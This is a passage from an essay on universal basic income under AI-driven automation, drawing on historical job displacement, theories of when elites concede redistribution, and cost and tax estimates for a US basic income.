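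Census records don't show how the former operators felt about losing their jobs. Some married women who stopped working may have suffered less shame than an unemployed man would have, since few people at the time expected them to have a job, but that wouldn't have helped a single woman who had to pay her own rent.

Among American workers exposed to AI in 2026, the pattern looks like the reverse of the telephone case, since the employment gap is among the young. The telephone case is encouraging for today's graduates only if other occupations hire them, as offices hired people who would otherwise have become operators. Dialling replaced one narrow job without replacing secretarial work, whereas a language model can do parts of many office jobs at once.

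### Robots and Chinese imports

American manufacturing areas suffered from both automation and a surge in imports after 1990, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Cheap furniture from China could close a factory in North Carolina without any machine taking over the work.

The evidence on technology comes mainly from studies of industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local areas whose industries were adopting robots at different rates. They estimated that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Estimates of the total loss during the 1990s and 2000s range from 420,000 to 750,000 jobs.

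The shock from trade with China was larger. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compares areas that made the kinds of goods China was exporting with areas that didn't. It attributes about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. A later study by Acemoglu, Autor and others estimates that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

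More people died in areas hit by either shock. In 2000, the United States decided to give China permanent access to low American tariffs. *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), by Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, reports that among white people, fatal drug overdoses rose more in the counties most exposed to the new competition. These deaths are evidence about losing factory jobs, but not about automation.

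*Death by Robots* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) studied automation itself and found that, between 1993 and 2007, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about four more per 100,000 women of that age. Around 2000, roughly 540 in every 100,000 American men of that age died each year, so eight more is an increase of about 1.5%. This is far smaller than the increases among displaced men in Denmark and Pennsylvania, but it is an average over all men of that age in the area, most of whom never lost a job to a robot. Suicides rose among middle-aged men, and overdoses rose among men of all ages and among women in their twenties.

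O'Brien and colleagues also found that, among middle-aged men, robots led to fewer extra deaths from suicide and overdose in states with more generous unemployment benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. This agrees with the earlier finding that suicides rise less with unemployment where benefits are higher. But the evidence on state policies is weaker than the main result, because generous states also tend to have higher minimum wages and stronger unions, which seemed to matter as well. Part of the protection may also have come from medical care, which a cash payment wouldn't supply.

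Men's standing seems to have suffered too. In a 2019 study of the marriage market, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition in industries that mainly employed men reduced marriage and births among young adults, and left more children living in poor single-parent homes. Competition in industries that mainly employed women did not reduce marriage. The researchers attribute this to men becoming less attractive as husbands when they earned less compared with women. A UBI would raise men's and women's incomes equally, without changing the difference between them. But it would make it easier for a poor couple to afford a family, so its effect on marriage is hard to predict.

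### How much of the loss the government replaced

The country as a whole probably gained from trade with China, mainly through cheaper goods. In theory, the people who gained could have compensated the people who lost, but they paid very little. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in areas where imports from China grew by an extra $1,000 per worker over a decade, wages and salaries fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per inhabitant. The extra transfers equalled roughly a tenth of the loss, or perhaps a sixth if both sums are counted per adult. Much of the $58 was medical spending, disability benefits and pensions, so some of it went to people who would not work again.

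Since 1962, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme had offered retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and it could extend their unemployment benefits while they trained. In Autor, Dorn and Hanson's comparison, it accounted for only about 23 cents of the $58, while disability insurance grew by more than thirty times as much.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was small partly because workers had to prove that trade had cost them their jobs, and those replaced by robots didn't qualify. Many factories closed after years of both automation and foreign competition, so an official had to decide which was to blame. The Basic Income Earth Network raises the same difficulty as an objection to payments for people displaced by AI, and the programme is decent historical evidence for it. A UBI would avoid the problem, and so would ordinary unemployment insurance, since eligibility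 doesn't depend on whether automation or trade caused the job loss.

Workers who did get into the programme seem to have benefited. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants who happened to get lenient officials with those who got strict ones. Accepted workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Congress let the authority to accept new groups of workers expire in 2022, before chatbots began to threaten office jobs.

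This evidence doesn't show that compensation is impossible, because the transfers came from programmes that Congress had designed for other purposes, such as supporting people too ill to work. Why legislators didn't do more depends on who held power, and the answer may differ between countries and periods.

### Workers whose incomes somebody protected

Germany wound down its coal mines far more gently. West Germany had about 600,000 coal miners in 1957, many of them in the Ruhr, and the last deep mine closed in 2018. Companies, unions and governments agreed to avoid compulsory layoffs. They moved younger men to other pits or trained them for other work, and paid older ones to retire early. This shows that a rich country can protect the incomes of displaced workers for decades. Whether the men were content is less clear, because no well-known study followed their wellbeing alongside that of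 similar men who kept their jobs. They may not have been, given the higher death rate among Austrian men who took early retirement.

New York's dockworkers came closer to a guaranteed income. When shipping containers threatened most of their jobs in the 1960s, their union accepted the new technology in return for guaranteed pay. From 1966 employers paid eligible men for at least 1,600 hours a year whether or not there was work, and later for 2,080 hours, a full-time year. The companies that gained from containers were paying the workers who lost. They agreed because the union could shut the port, a threat the weavers could never make, since their unions were illegal until 1824.

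The sociologist William DiFazio spent time with some of these men in Brooklyn and described them in *Longshoremen* (1985). Many spent more time with their families and neighbours and were not eager to go back to loading ships. They had not become idle and apathetic like the villagers of Marienthal. This is the most hopeful historical evidence that money can make up for lost work, but DiFazio studied a small, close community and had no comparison group. The men who got the guarantee also had an unusually strong union and a job that had always been dangerous and irregular.

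The pay also differed from a basic income because the men had to report to a hiring centre to collect it and had to take work if there was any. Reporting there gave them somewhere to go in the morning and colleagues to meet. They were also still dockworkers, at least officially, and everyone around them knew they had won the money in a hard bargain. According to identity theory, they should have suffered much less than people who are simply unemployed.

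No large group of workers has lost its occupation to machines and then received a secure, unconditional income for life. What happened to the weavers, operators and factory workers shows how badly displacement can go without much money, but not how much of the damage a UBI would have prevented. These workers also didn't live in an economy that was running out of work for people to do. The weavers' children could find jobs in factories and on the railways, but nobody knows whether a displaced translator's children will have similar alternatives.

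## When elites have resisted redistribution and when they have conceded it

New York's dockworkers won guaranteed pay because they could shut the port. Britain's handloom weavers had no comparable threat to make, and Parliament gave them nothing. But governments have sometimes paid out without any danger of revolt, and in one case organised welfare recipients helped to defeat a guaranteed income.

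"Elites" here means the rulers, legislators, large employers and richest taxpayers who could grant or block a payment. They often disagree with each other.

### Why a majority might vote itself money

In a democracy, people with below-average incomes outnumber the rest and could vote to tax them. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, built a model of this. The government taxes all earnings at a single rate and shares the revenue equally, so the transfer in their model is in effect a UBI. A few very high earners pull the mean income above the median, and the voter in the middle therefore gains from the scheme. This voter still doesn't want a tax of 100%, because people work less as the tax rises. Their preferred rate satisfies:

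mean income + t × (change in mean income as t rises) = the voter's own income

Here t is the tax rate. The left side is what a slightly higher tax adds to everyone's transfer, and the right side is what it costs this voter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mean income is $80,000 at a tax rate of 40%, the middle voter earns $60,000, and each extra percentage point of tax lowers mean income by $500. Raising the rate by one point from 40% brings in $800 per person but loses $200 because people earn less, so the transfer each person receives grows by $600. The middle voter's tax bill also grows by $600, so they prefer a rate of 40%. A middle voter who earned $70,000 would want only 30%.

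The model gives reason for optimism about redistribution under automation. If machines raise their owners' incomes while the median income stagnates, the median voter should want more redistribution. A voter with no earnings wants whatever tax rate raises the most revenue, and such people would decide elections if most voters lost their jobs. However, the model doesn't include capital, so it can't show what happens if the machines' owners move their money abroad.

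Evidence from rich democracies contradicts the Meltzer-Richard model. Huber, Machtei and Stephens (2023), in *Testing Theories of Redistribution*, compared 504 country-years between 1969 and 2019 and found that governments redistributed less where mean income was further above median income. *Goodbye to Meltzer-Richard* reports the same result for 589 country-years. In both studies, redistribution also depended on which parties were in government.

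Huber and colleagues favour the theory that economic inequality leads to political inequality unless unions and left-wing parties organise people with lower incomes. If they are right, automation could increase the need for redistribution while weakening the organisations that usually win it. But none of these countries had mass unemployment caused by machines, and voters might behave differently in one that did.

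### Concessions under threat

Before most people could vote, rulers still sometimes gave way. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that they did so mainly because they feared revolution. Their elite is a rich minority that holds all political power, and the poor can overthrow it in some periods but not in others. A much simplified version of the choice is that elites concede if:

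C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the cost of the concession, L is what elites would lose in a successful revolt, p₀ is the chance of one if they refuse, and p₁ is the chance if they concede. All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Cost of conceding (C) | Loss in a revolt (L) | Risk if they refuse (p₀) | Risk if they concede (p₁) | Expected loss avoided | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unrest | $0.5 trillion | $8 trillion | 10% | 2% | $0.64 trillion | Concede |
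| Unrest that money would hardly calm | $0.5 trillion | $8 trillion | 10% | 8% | $0.16 trillion | Refuse |
| Automated policing halves the risk | $0.5 trillion | $8 trillion | 5% | 1% | $0.32 trillion | Refuse |
| Automated policing, and elites are ten times richer | $0.5 trillion | $80 trillion | 5% | 1% | $3.2 trillion | Concede |

The last two rows show why the model gives no clear forecast for AI. Better policing makes refusal safer, but greater wealth gives elites more to lose and makes it easier for them to pay. The inequality also treats elites as one person, although each rich taxpayer would prefer the others to pay.

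Acemoglu and Robinson argue that whether rulers can keep power by promising redistribution depends on whether the poor can believe them. Suppose unelected rulers promise everyone $10,000 a year but pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is one year in ten, the promise is worth an average of $1,000 a year, and the poor may revolt while they have the chance. Rulers can then prevent a revolt only by sharing power, since voters can keep the payments going after the threat has passed. But if the poor are organised enough to threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth $9,000 a year, and rulers can buy peace without giving anyone the vote. On this argument, a UBI that a government granted in a panic would be worth little to people who could not defend it later.

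Some historical evidence strongly supports the theory. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867. Sweden's upper classes accepted full democracy in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and large protests at home. Elites have also given up property under threat. When the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared communism, South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter soon afterwards.

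Revolutions abroad provide a better test, because they can frighten rulers whose own subjects are no angrier than before. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But ideas also spread across borders, so the timing doesn't prove that fear caused the reforms.

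Party rivalry could also explain why British politicians extended the vote, since each party hoped the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives passed the 1867 reform even though it gave the vote mostly to townspeople who were unlikely to support them, and that they lost the next election.

Threats seem to have won people the vote more reliably than they have won them money. Farm labourers rioted across southern England in 1830, and four years later Parliament passed a harsher Poor Law. Most British men could vote after 1884, but the first state pensions came only in 1908.

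### War, fairness and catastrophe

Scheve and Stasavage found in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* that democracy alone was not enough to produce heavy taxes on the rich. They collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries over two centuries, and found only very weak evidence that governments raised these taxes when inequality was high.

Mass war led governments to tax the rich more heavily. In Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve says that no country in the study taxed the highest incomes at more than 10% before 1914, but top rates went above 70% among the countries that raised mass armies for the First World War. Scheve and Stasavage think the reason was fairness. The state was conscripting ordinary men while factory owners stayed at home and profited from war orders. Taxing the rich was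 a way to make up for this, and the British Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth". The argument persuaded even people who normally favoured one tax rate for everyone, but it lost its force as memories of the war faded, and top rates came down.

Scheve and Stasavage don't expect a repeat, because drones and precision weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. But their theory requires only that the state has visibly favoured the rich. Voters might come to think it has favoured AI companies, for example if governments gave them cheap land and electricity while their products put people out of work. A politician could then present a tax on the companies as repayment, which would probably be more persuasive than just pointing out that shareholders had become very rich.

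Their data also contain some encouragement for supporters of UBI. Government revenue in these countries rose from about 20% of GDP in 1950 to an eventual 43%, while top tax rates on the rich were falling. Taxes that nearly everyone pays funded the growth of welfare states. A large transfer programme therefore doesn't have to wait until voters are ready to tax the rich at 70% again.

The historian Walter Scheidel is more pessimistic. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), he attributes every major fall in inequality to mass war, violent revolution, state collapse or a lethal epidemic. Plagues, for example, killed so many workers that wages rose and rents fell. Land reform reduced inequality most when it involved violence or the threat of it. His most promising peaceful case is Latin America in the early 2000s, where inequality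 fell only modestly.

Scheidel's theory is hard to test for the period that matters most, the decades after 1945, because he counts the low inequality in rich countries during those years as a delayed effect of the world wars, even in countries that did not fight. Iacono, in *Book Review*, wants more research on peaceful levelling. The bigger problem with applying the theory to UBI is that it explains falls in inequality, whereas a UBI only has to guarantee a minimum income. If everyone's income doubles, inequality stays the same but the poorest people can buy twice as much. Even if only catastrophes make societies much more equal, governments may still be able to prevent destitution in peacetime.

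### Bismarck's insurance for workers

The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and pensions for old age and disability in 1889. He wanted to keep workers away from socialism, and he combined these benefits with repression, having persuaded parliament in 1878 to ban socialist organisations and newspapers.

This is the standard example of a concession made out of fear, and it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, which made the threat lasting and the promise of benefits believable. Although men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, landlords controlled voting in the countryside, parliament could not appoint ministers, and the elite kept power until 1918.

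The concession was also cheap. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance and half of those for pensions, to which the state added a small subsidy, and old-age pensions began only at 70. Bismarck had wanted the state to pay part of the cost of accident insurance too, so that workers would feel grateful to it, but parliament refused. The programme failed to stop socialism. The Social Democrats won about 300,000 votes in 1881 and 1.4 million in 1890. But the insurance survived Bismarck, the monarchy and two world wars, so a benefit introduced for cynical reasons can still last.

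### American employers and Social Security

The Social Security Act of 1935, passed during the Depression, created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance in the United States. Scholars disagree about whether big business wanted it.

Peter Swenson argues in *Capitalists against Markets* (2002) that many large employers supported the Social Security Act of 1935. Companies that already paid good wages and pensions were losing business to rivals that paid neither, and a national payroll tax would make those rivals bear some of the same costs. Executives from General Electric, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Eastman Kodak advised the government on the plans for the law. Swenson thinks the reformers shaped it with such employers in mind.

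Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson replied in the same year, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, that most employers opposed the law and that the friendly executives were unrepresentative. The National Association of Manufacturers fought it. Hacker and Pierson argued that the executives who cooperated had concluded that some law was coming and hoped to limit the damage. One proposal they had reason to fear came from Francis Townsend, a retired doctor whose plan had millions of supporters. It would have paid $200 a month, roughly twice an average worker's earnings, to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month.

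A company that supports a basic income today because it wants the programme may defend it later, while one that accepts it only to avoid something worse may try to weaken it once the pressure is gone. One way to tell them apart is by what employers did when they felt safe. Before the Depression, they defeated one state proposal after another, often by warning that a state with its own payroll tax would lose factories to its neighbours. By the end of 1934, only Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law. Hacker and Pierson point out that this warning became much less persuasive once Congress acted for the whole country.

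They seem to have the better case on the origins of the law. Swenson's account better explains why it lasted, since many large firms soon adjusted their own pensions to fit it. Marion Folsom, the Kodak executive, later ran the federal department in charge of Social Security.

The law was also narrower than its reputation suggests. Workers and employers paid for the pensions through equal payroll taxes, and the programme at first excluded farm and domestic workers, among them most Black workers in the South. Historians disagree about whether Southern politicians insisted on the exclusion to keep labour cheap or officials thought the taxes would be too hard to collect from these workers.

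### The guaranteed income that died in the Senate

The United States came closest to a guaranteed income for families in August 1969, when President Richard Nixon, a Republican, announced the Family Assistance Plan. The plan was a kind of negative income tax for families with children. A family of four with no earnings would receive $1,600 a year, about two-fifths of the poverty line. The family could earn $720 before the payment began to shrink, by 50 cents for each further dollar, reaching zero at earnings of $3,920. Unlike a UBI, the plan required most adults who could work to register for jobs or training.

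The House of Representatives passed Nixon's Family Assistance Plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. In November the Senate Finance Committee voted it down 10 to 6. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but the Senate did not pass that one either.

Its opponents had little in common:

- Conservative senators objected that it would discourage work. John Williams of Delaware produced charts showing that some families would end up poorer if they earned more, because they would also lose food stamps, public housing and medical care.
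- Many Southern politicians feared for the supply of cheap labour, since in the poorest counties the payment would have competed with local wages.
- The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, wanted $5,500 a year and no work requirement. Many of its members lived in northern states that already paid more than $1,600. Some liberal senators sided with it.

Business was also divided. The Chamber of Commerce campaigned against the plan, while the National Association of Manufacturers, which had fought Social Security, supported it. It is therefore hard to describe the plan's defeat as a united elite refusing money to the poor. The threat model doesn't explain much of the outcome either, since American cities had seen several summers of riots before 1969 and the plan still failed.

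Public opinion was probably an obstacle too. In a Gallup poll in 1968, 58% of Americans opposed a guaranteed income and 36% supported it, but 78% favoured guaranteeing people enough work. The sociologist Brian Steensland argues in *The Failed Welfare Revolution* (2008) that the plan offended many people because it put the working poor in the same programme as people on welfare. Supplemental Security Income, which Congress passed in 1972, fits that explanation. It guarantees a minimum income to people who are old, blind or disabled, none of whom the public expected to work. The norm that people should work, which makes unemployment so painful, may also make voters reluctant to pay people who break it.

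### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays a small annual income to almost every resident, a policy it adopted without the threat of a revolt. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Jay Hammond, the Republican governor, then pushed for the fund to pay residents a dividend. The state had quickly spent $900 million from an early sale of oil leases, and Hammond thought that politicians would leave the fund alone if every voter got a cheque from it. His original plan favoured long-standing residents, but the US Supreme Court struck it down. In 1982 the state paid each resident $1,000.

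The concession was unusually easy because the money came from oil companies, no Alaskan's taxes went up, and the state had abolished its income tax two years earlier. For a long time, the dividend protected the fund as Hammond had hoped. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no.

Then oil revenue collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the next year the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend, like any other spending, needed an annual vote of the legislature. The amount has since risen and fallen with the budget. In 2025 it was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

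Alaska could have brought back an income tax instead of cutting its dividend. Economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage calculated in 2016 that, of the main options, cutting the dividend would hurt poor families most, since $1,000 is a much larger share of a small income. Richer Alaskans would have paid more under an income tax. Even a popular universal payment can therefore be cut when the alternative is a tax on higher earners. Still, the dividend has lasted more than forty years, longer than most other cash programmes for working-age people.

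### Cheques in the pandemic

In March 2020 the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a law that sent $1,200 to most adults and $500 for most children. Two more rounds of $600 and $1,400 followed, and the three together cost more than $800 billion. Everyone below an income limit qualified, whether or not they had lost a job. The March 2020 law also created a weekly supplement to unemployment benefits.

Legislators in 2020 acted because they feared an economic collapse, which would have hurt company profits and share prices as well as workers. Fear of revolt played little part. To cover this case, the inequality would need another term for what elites gain when other people have money to spend. The government also borrowed the money, so rich taxpayers faced no immediate bill, and business owners received a great deal. The Paycheck Protection Program lent companies about $800 billion and forgave most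 of the loans. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of that money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

In 2021 Congress temporarily raised the tax credit for children and paid half of it in monthly instalments, including to parents with no earnings. Child poverty, by the measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2%. The House voted to extend the increase, but no Republican senator supported it, and neither did the Democrat Joe Manchin, who wanted a work requirement. Child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the higher credit and the pandemic stimulus cheques had ended.

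The pandemic showed that a government can send money to nearly everyone within weeks, but it gives less reason to expect the payments to continue after the emergency ends. That is a problem for people displaced by AI, because their jobs may disappear one firm at a time, without an emergency that Congress would recognise.

### Whose preferences become American policy

Individual cases can support almost any view of elites, so the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Pollsters had asked Americans about these proposals between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90% of the population, measured the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change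 within four years.

When Gilens and Page considered middle-income people's support for a policy alone, it seemed to affect whether the policy became law. Its effect was close to zero once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. Policies that few affluent people supported became law about 18% of the time, compared with about 45% for policies that most of them supported.

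The data do not establish the claim, reported in newspapers, that the United States was an oligarchy. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same 1,779 proposals in 2017 and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class were on the same side in about 90% of them. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Such frequent agreement also makes it difficult to tell, with any statistical method, which group the government is following.

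Gilens responds that getting what one wants because richer people happen to want it too is a poor kind of influence. It would fail when interests diverge, as they could over a UBI funded by taxes on high incomes. An average over all kinds of policy, from abortion to trade, is weak evidence about such cases.

The "affluent" in this study are also not very rich. Someone at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a dentist than a major shareholder in an AI company. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 much wealthier people around Chicago in 2011. They found that 23% thought the government should provide a decent standard of living for the unemployed, compared with 50% of the general public. Only 8% wanted it to provide jobs for everyone who couldn't find one, compared with 53% of the public. The sample is tiny, but the very rich and the general public clearly differed on these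 two questions, unlike on most others.

Money in politics can't fully explain low taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage note that Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, although private money plays a much smaller part in Swedish politics than in American politics.

### Whether automation removes workers' leverage

However often elites have conceded redistribution in the past, they needed the work of the people they were dealing with. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could end that need. They compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it doesn't depend on taxing what they earn. If machines did most of the work, every government could be in that position, and companies would not need to attract staff with good pay.

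Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and this gave people influence beyond their votes. A ruler had to worry about strikes, tax evasion and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could weaken this influence without anyone planning it, since each ministry and company would adopt AI simply because it worked better. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws, and would lose less by ignoring voters.

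In the threat model, this lowers p₀. Workers also lose the ability to threaten a strike, which is much easier to carry out than a revolution and which worked for the dockworkers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that redistribution by the state could add to the danger. A government needs the taxes that wage earners pay, but it would need nothing from people living on a UBI, who would depend on it for their income. The payment would solve their economic problem by making them more dependent on politics, just as their political influence was declining.

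Experience in oil states gives this argument only partial support. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in oil and gas revenue between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still above 100. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south when he began to build schools and clinics. That supports the threat model, but it isn't very reassuring, because a ruler with automated surveillance and weapons might have defeated the rebels without providing these services.

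Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it saved the revenue in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Many oil states may have been badly governed before they found oil. The comparison with AI is therefore most worrying for countries whose institutions are already weak.

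The argument also holds only if machines replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did a fifth of jobs, those workers could strike, and a strike by the technicians who maintained the power supply of data centres would be hard to ignore.

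### Votes and a cheaper income floor

Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that only useful workers get paid. Most American pensioners don't work, so they can't strike, yet Social Security is the largest programme in the federal budget. President George W. Bush tried to divert part of it into private accounts in 2005, but the plan never came to a vote, even though his party controlled both houses of Congress. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the programme made old people powerful by giving them an income to defend and the free time to do so. A UBI might give everyone political power in the same way.

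Pensioners have advantages that displaced workers would lack. They paid contributions, so the public thinks they have earned the money, and younger voters expect to be old one day. They also live in countries where most adults still work. But their example shows that votes can protect an income for decades even when its recipients have no economic leverage. It also suggests that people would be wise to establish a payment while their labour is still needed.

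A further reply is that the floor would get cheaper. If the payment rises only with prices and the population stays the same, its share of the economy after n years of growth at rate g is:

share after n years = share today / (1 + g)ⁿ

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the 340 million people in a $30 trillion economy would cost $4.08 trillion, or 13.6% of GDP, before taxes recover any of it.

| Growth per year, after inflation | Share of GDP today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
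|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.6% | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 5.2% | 2.0% |

If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year, then after twenty years elites could fund the whole payment with 2% of the economy's output. Refusing would save them little, so even a small risk of unrest or a little generosity might persuade them to pay.

However, a low cost hasn't always been enough to sustain redistribution. Congress let the larger child tax credit of 2021 lapse, though it cost a little over $100 billion, less than half a percent of American GDP. The calculation also assumes that $12,000 will keep buying the same things. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI companies could outbid households for land and energy, which might make housing and heating prices rise much faster than the general price index.

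The saving also comes entirely from letting recipients fall behind average income. In the example, $12,000 is 13.6% of GDP per person today but would be 2% after twenty years of 10% growth. It would still cover the same food and rent if prices stayed stable, but people who care how their income compares with others' would feel much poorer. A government could link the payment to average income instead, but the cost would then stay at 13.6% of GDP.

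## Budgets and economic models of a universal income and its rivals

### What $1,000 a month for everyone would cost

The United States had about 342 million people in November 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited in GOBankingRates' *If the Top 1% Paid Double in Taxes*. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that the federal government collected $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion in the first eleven months of fiscal 2026. At that pace, the payments would take nearly four-fifths of a full year's revenue, and borrowing the money would roughly triple the deficit. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Debatable* gives a lower cost of $3.7 trillion, enough to pay about 308 million people.

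Excluding the rich from a universal payment saves very little because there are too few of them. In September 2026, President Trump promised a single payment of $5,000 to every adult citizen. This would cost more than $1.2 trillion, according to *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits. The economist Kent Smetters calculated that the payment would still cost about $1.15 trillion if it excluded households with incomes above $400,000 (Fortune, 2026).

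A government can recover far more through taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) put taxable personal income at roughly 80% of American GDP in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In a $30 trillion economy that is $24 trillion, so an extra flat tax of about 17% on all personal income would pay for the whole UBI. They also calculate that a flat income tax replacing every existing American tax would need a rate of 31%. Adding the UBI would raise the rate to 48%.

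The table shows four people who live alone and whose incomes average $70,000, about the national average per person. All four receive the UBI, and a 17.1% tax pays for it.

| Income | Extra tax | UBI | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $5,143 | $12,000 | +$6,857 |
| $70,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $180,000 | $30,857 | $12,000 | −$18,857 |
| Total: $280,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |

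The gross cost is $48,000, but only $18,857 moves from one person to another. The rest is tax that people get straight back. If American incomes were distributed like those of these four people, the net cost of the $4.1 trillion UBI would be about $1.6 trillion. Opponents of UBI tend to quote the gross cost and supporters the net cost. The net cost better measures what richer people would lose, but the gross cost determines how far tax rates must rise. In this example, everyone, including the person on $30,000, loses an extra 17 cents of each additional dollar they earn.

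Rossbach and Widerquist, in *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967-2024*, estimate a much lower net cost of $784 billion, or 2.67% of GDP, although their UBI is larger, at $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child. The main reason is their 50% tax rate. A single adult in their scheme stops gaining at an income of $32,000, whereas in the four-person example people gain until they earn $70,000. The same tax rate that keeps the net cost low also means that someone who takes a part-time job for $10,000 a year keeps only half of it. Rossbach and Widerquist also find that the same UBI would have cost 9.35% of GDP in 1967. The economy has grown a great deal since then, while the official poverty line, which the payment slightly exceeds, has risen only with prices.

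The 17% tax rate holds only if nobody earns less because of the payment or the tax. In the German trial, lost revenue came to roughly 8% of the payment, which would add about $330 billion a year to the cost here. The German recipients did not pay a new tax, so the loss here could well be larger.

### Wage taxes when machines do more of the work

Korinek and Lockwood's main worry is that governments rely heavily on taxing wages. If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 30%, a 30% tax on wages would raise 9% of national income instead of 18%. The government could raise the rate, but people would then work less, and at some point a higher rate would bring in less money. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise is:

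maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share, and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when they keep less of their pay. The table assumes that ε is 0.5.

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes together currently raise about 25% of GDP, and the UBI would need nearly another 14% of GDP. On these assumptions, wage taxes alone could not raise the combined amount once labour's share fell below about half, even at rates that no electorate would accept. If labour's share fell to 10%, wage taxes could not pay for the UBI even if the government spent money on nothing else.

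Automation should also make the economy larger, though, so total wages could grow even as labour's share of income fell. If that share halved while output tripled, total wages would rise by half. Wage taxes might then cover a UBI that rose only with prices, but not one that grew as fast as the economy.

### Taxing consumption, capital, rents or AI

Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. They show that a constant tax on purchases is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25% tax on purchases, for example, works like a 20% tax on both. Shareholders who have never earned a wage would pay the consumption tax whenever they spent their dividends. Unlike a tax on profits, it doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend the money now or in ten years.

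The usual objection to consumption taxes is that they are regressive, since poor people spend a larger share of their income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) make this objection in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* and add that such a tax also reduces what a UBI can buy. At a 25% rate, $12,000 buys goods worth $9,600 before tax, so the payment would have to be $15,000 to buy as much as before. People with no other income would still be much better off. Korinek and Lockwood worry more about evasion and about people avoiding the tax by doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand.

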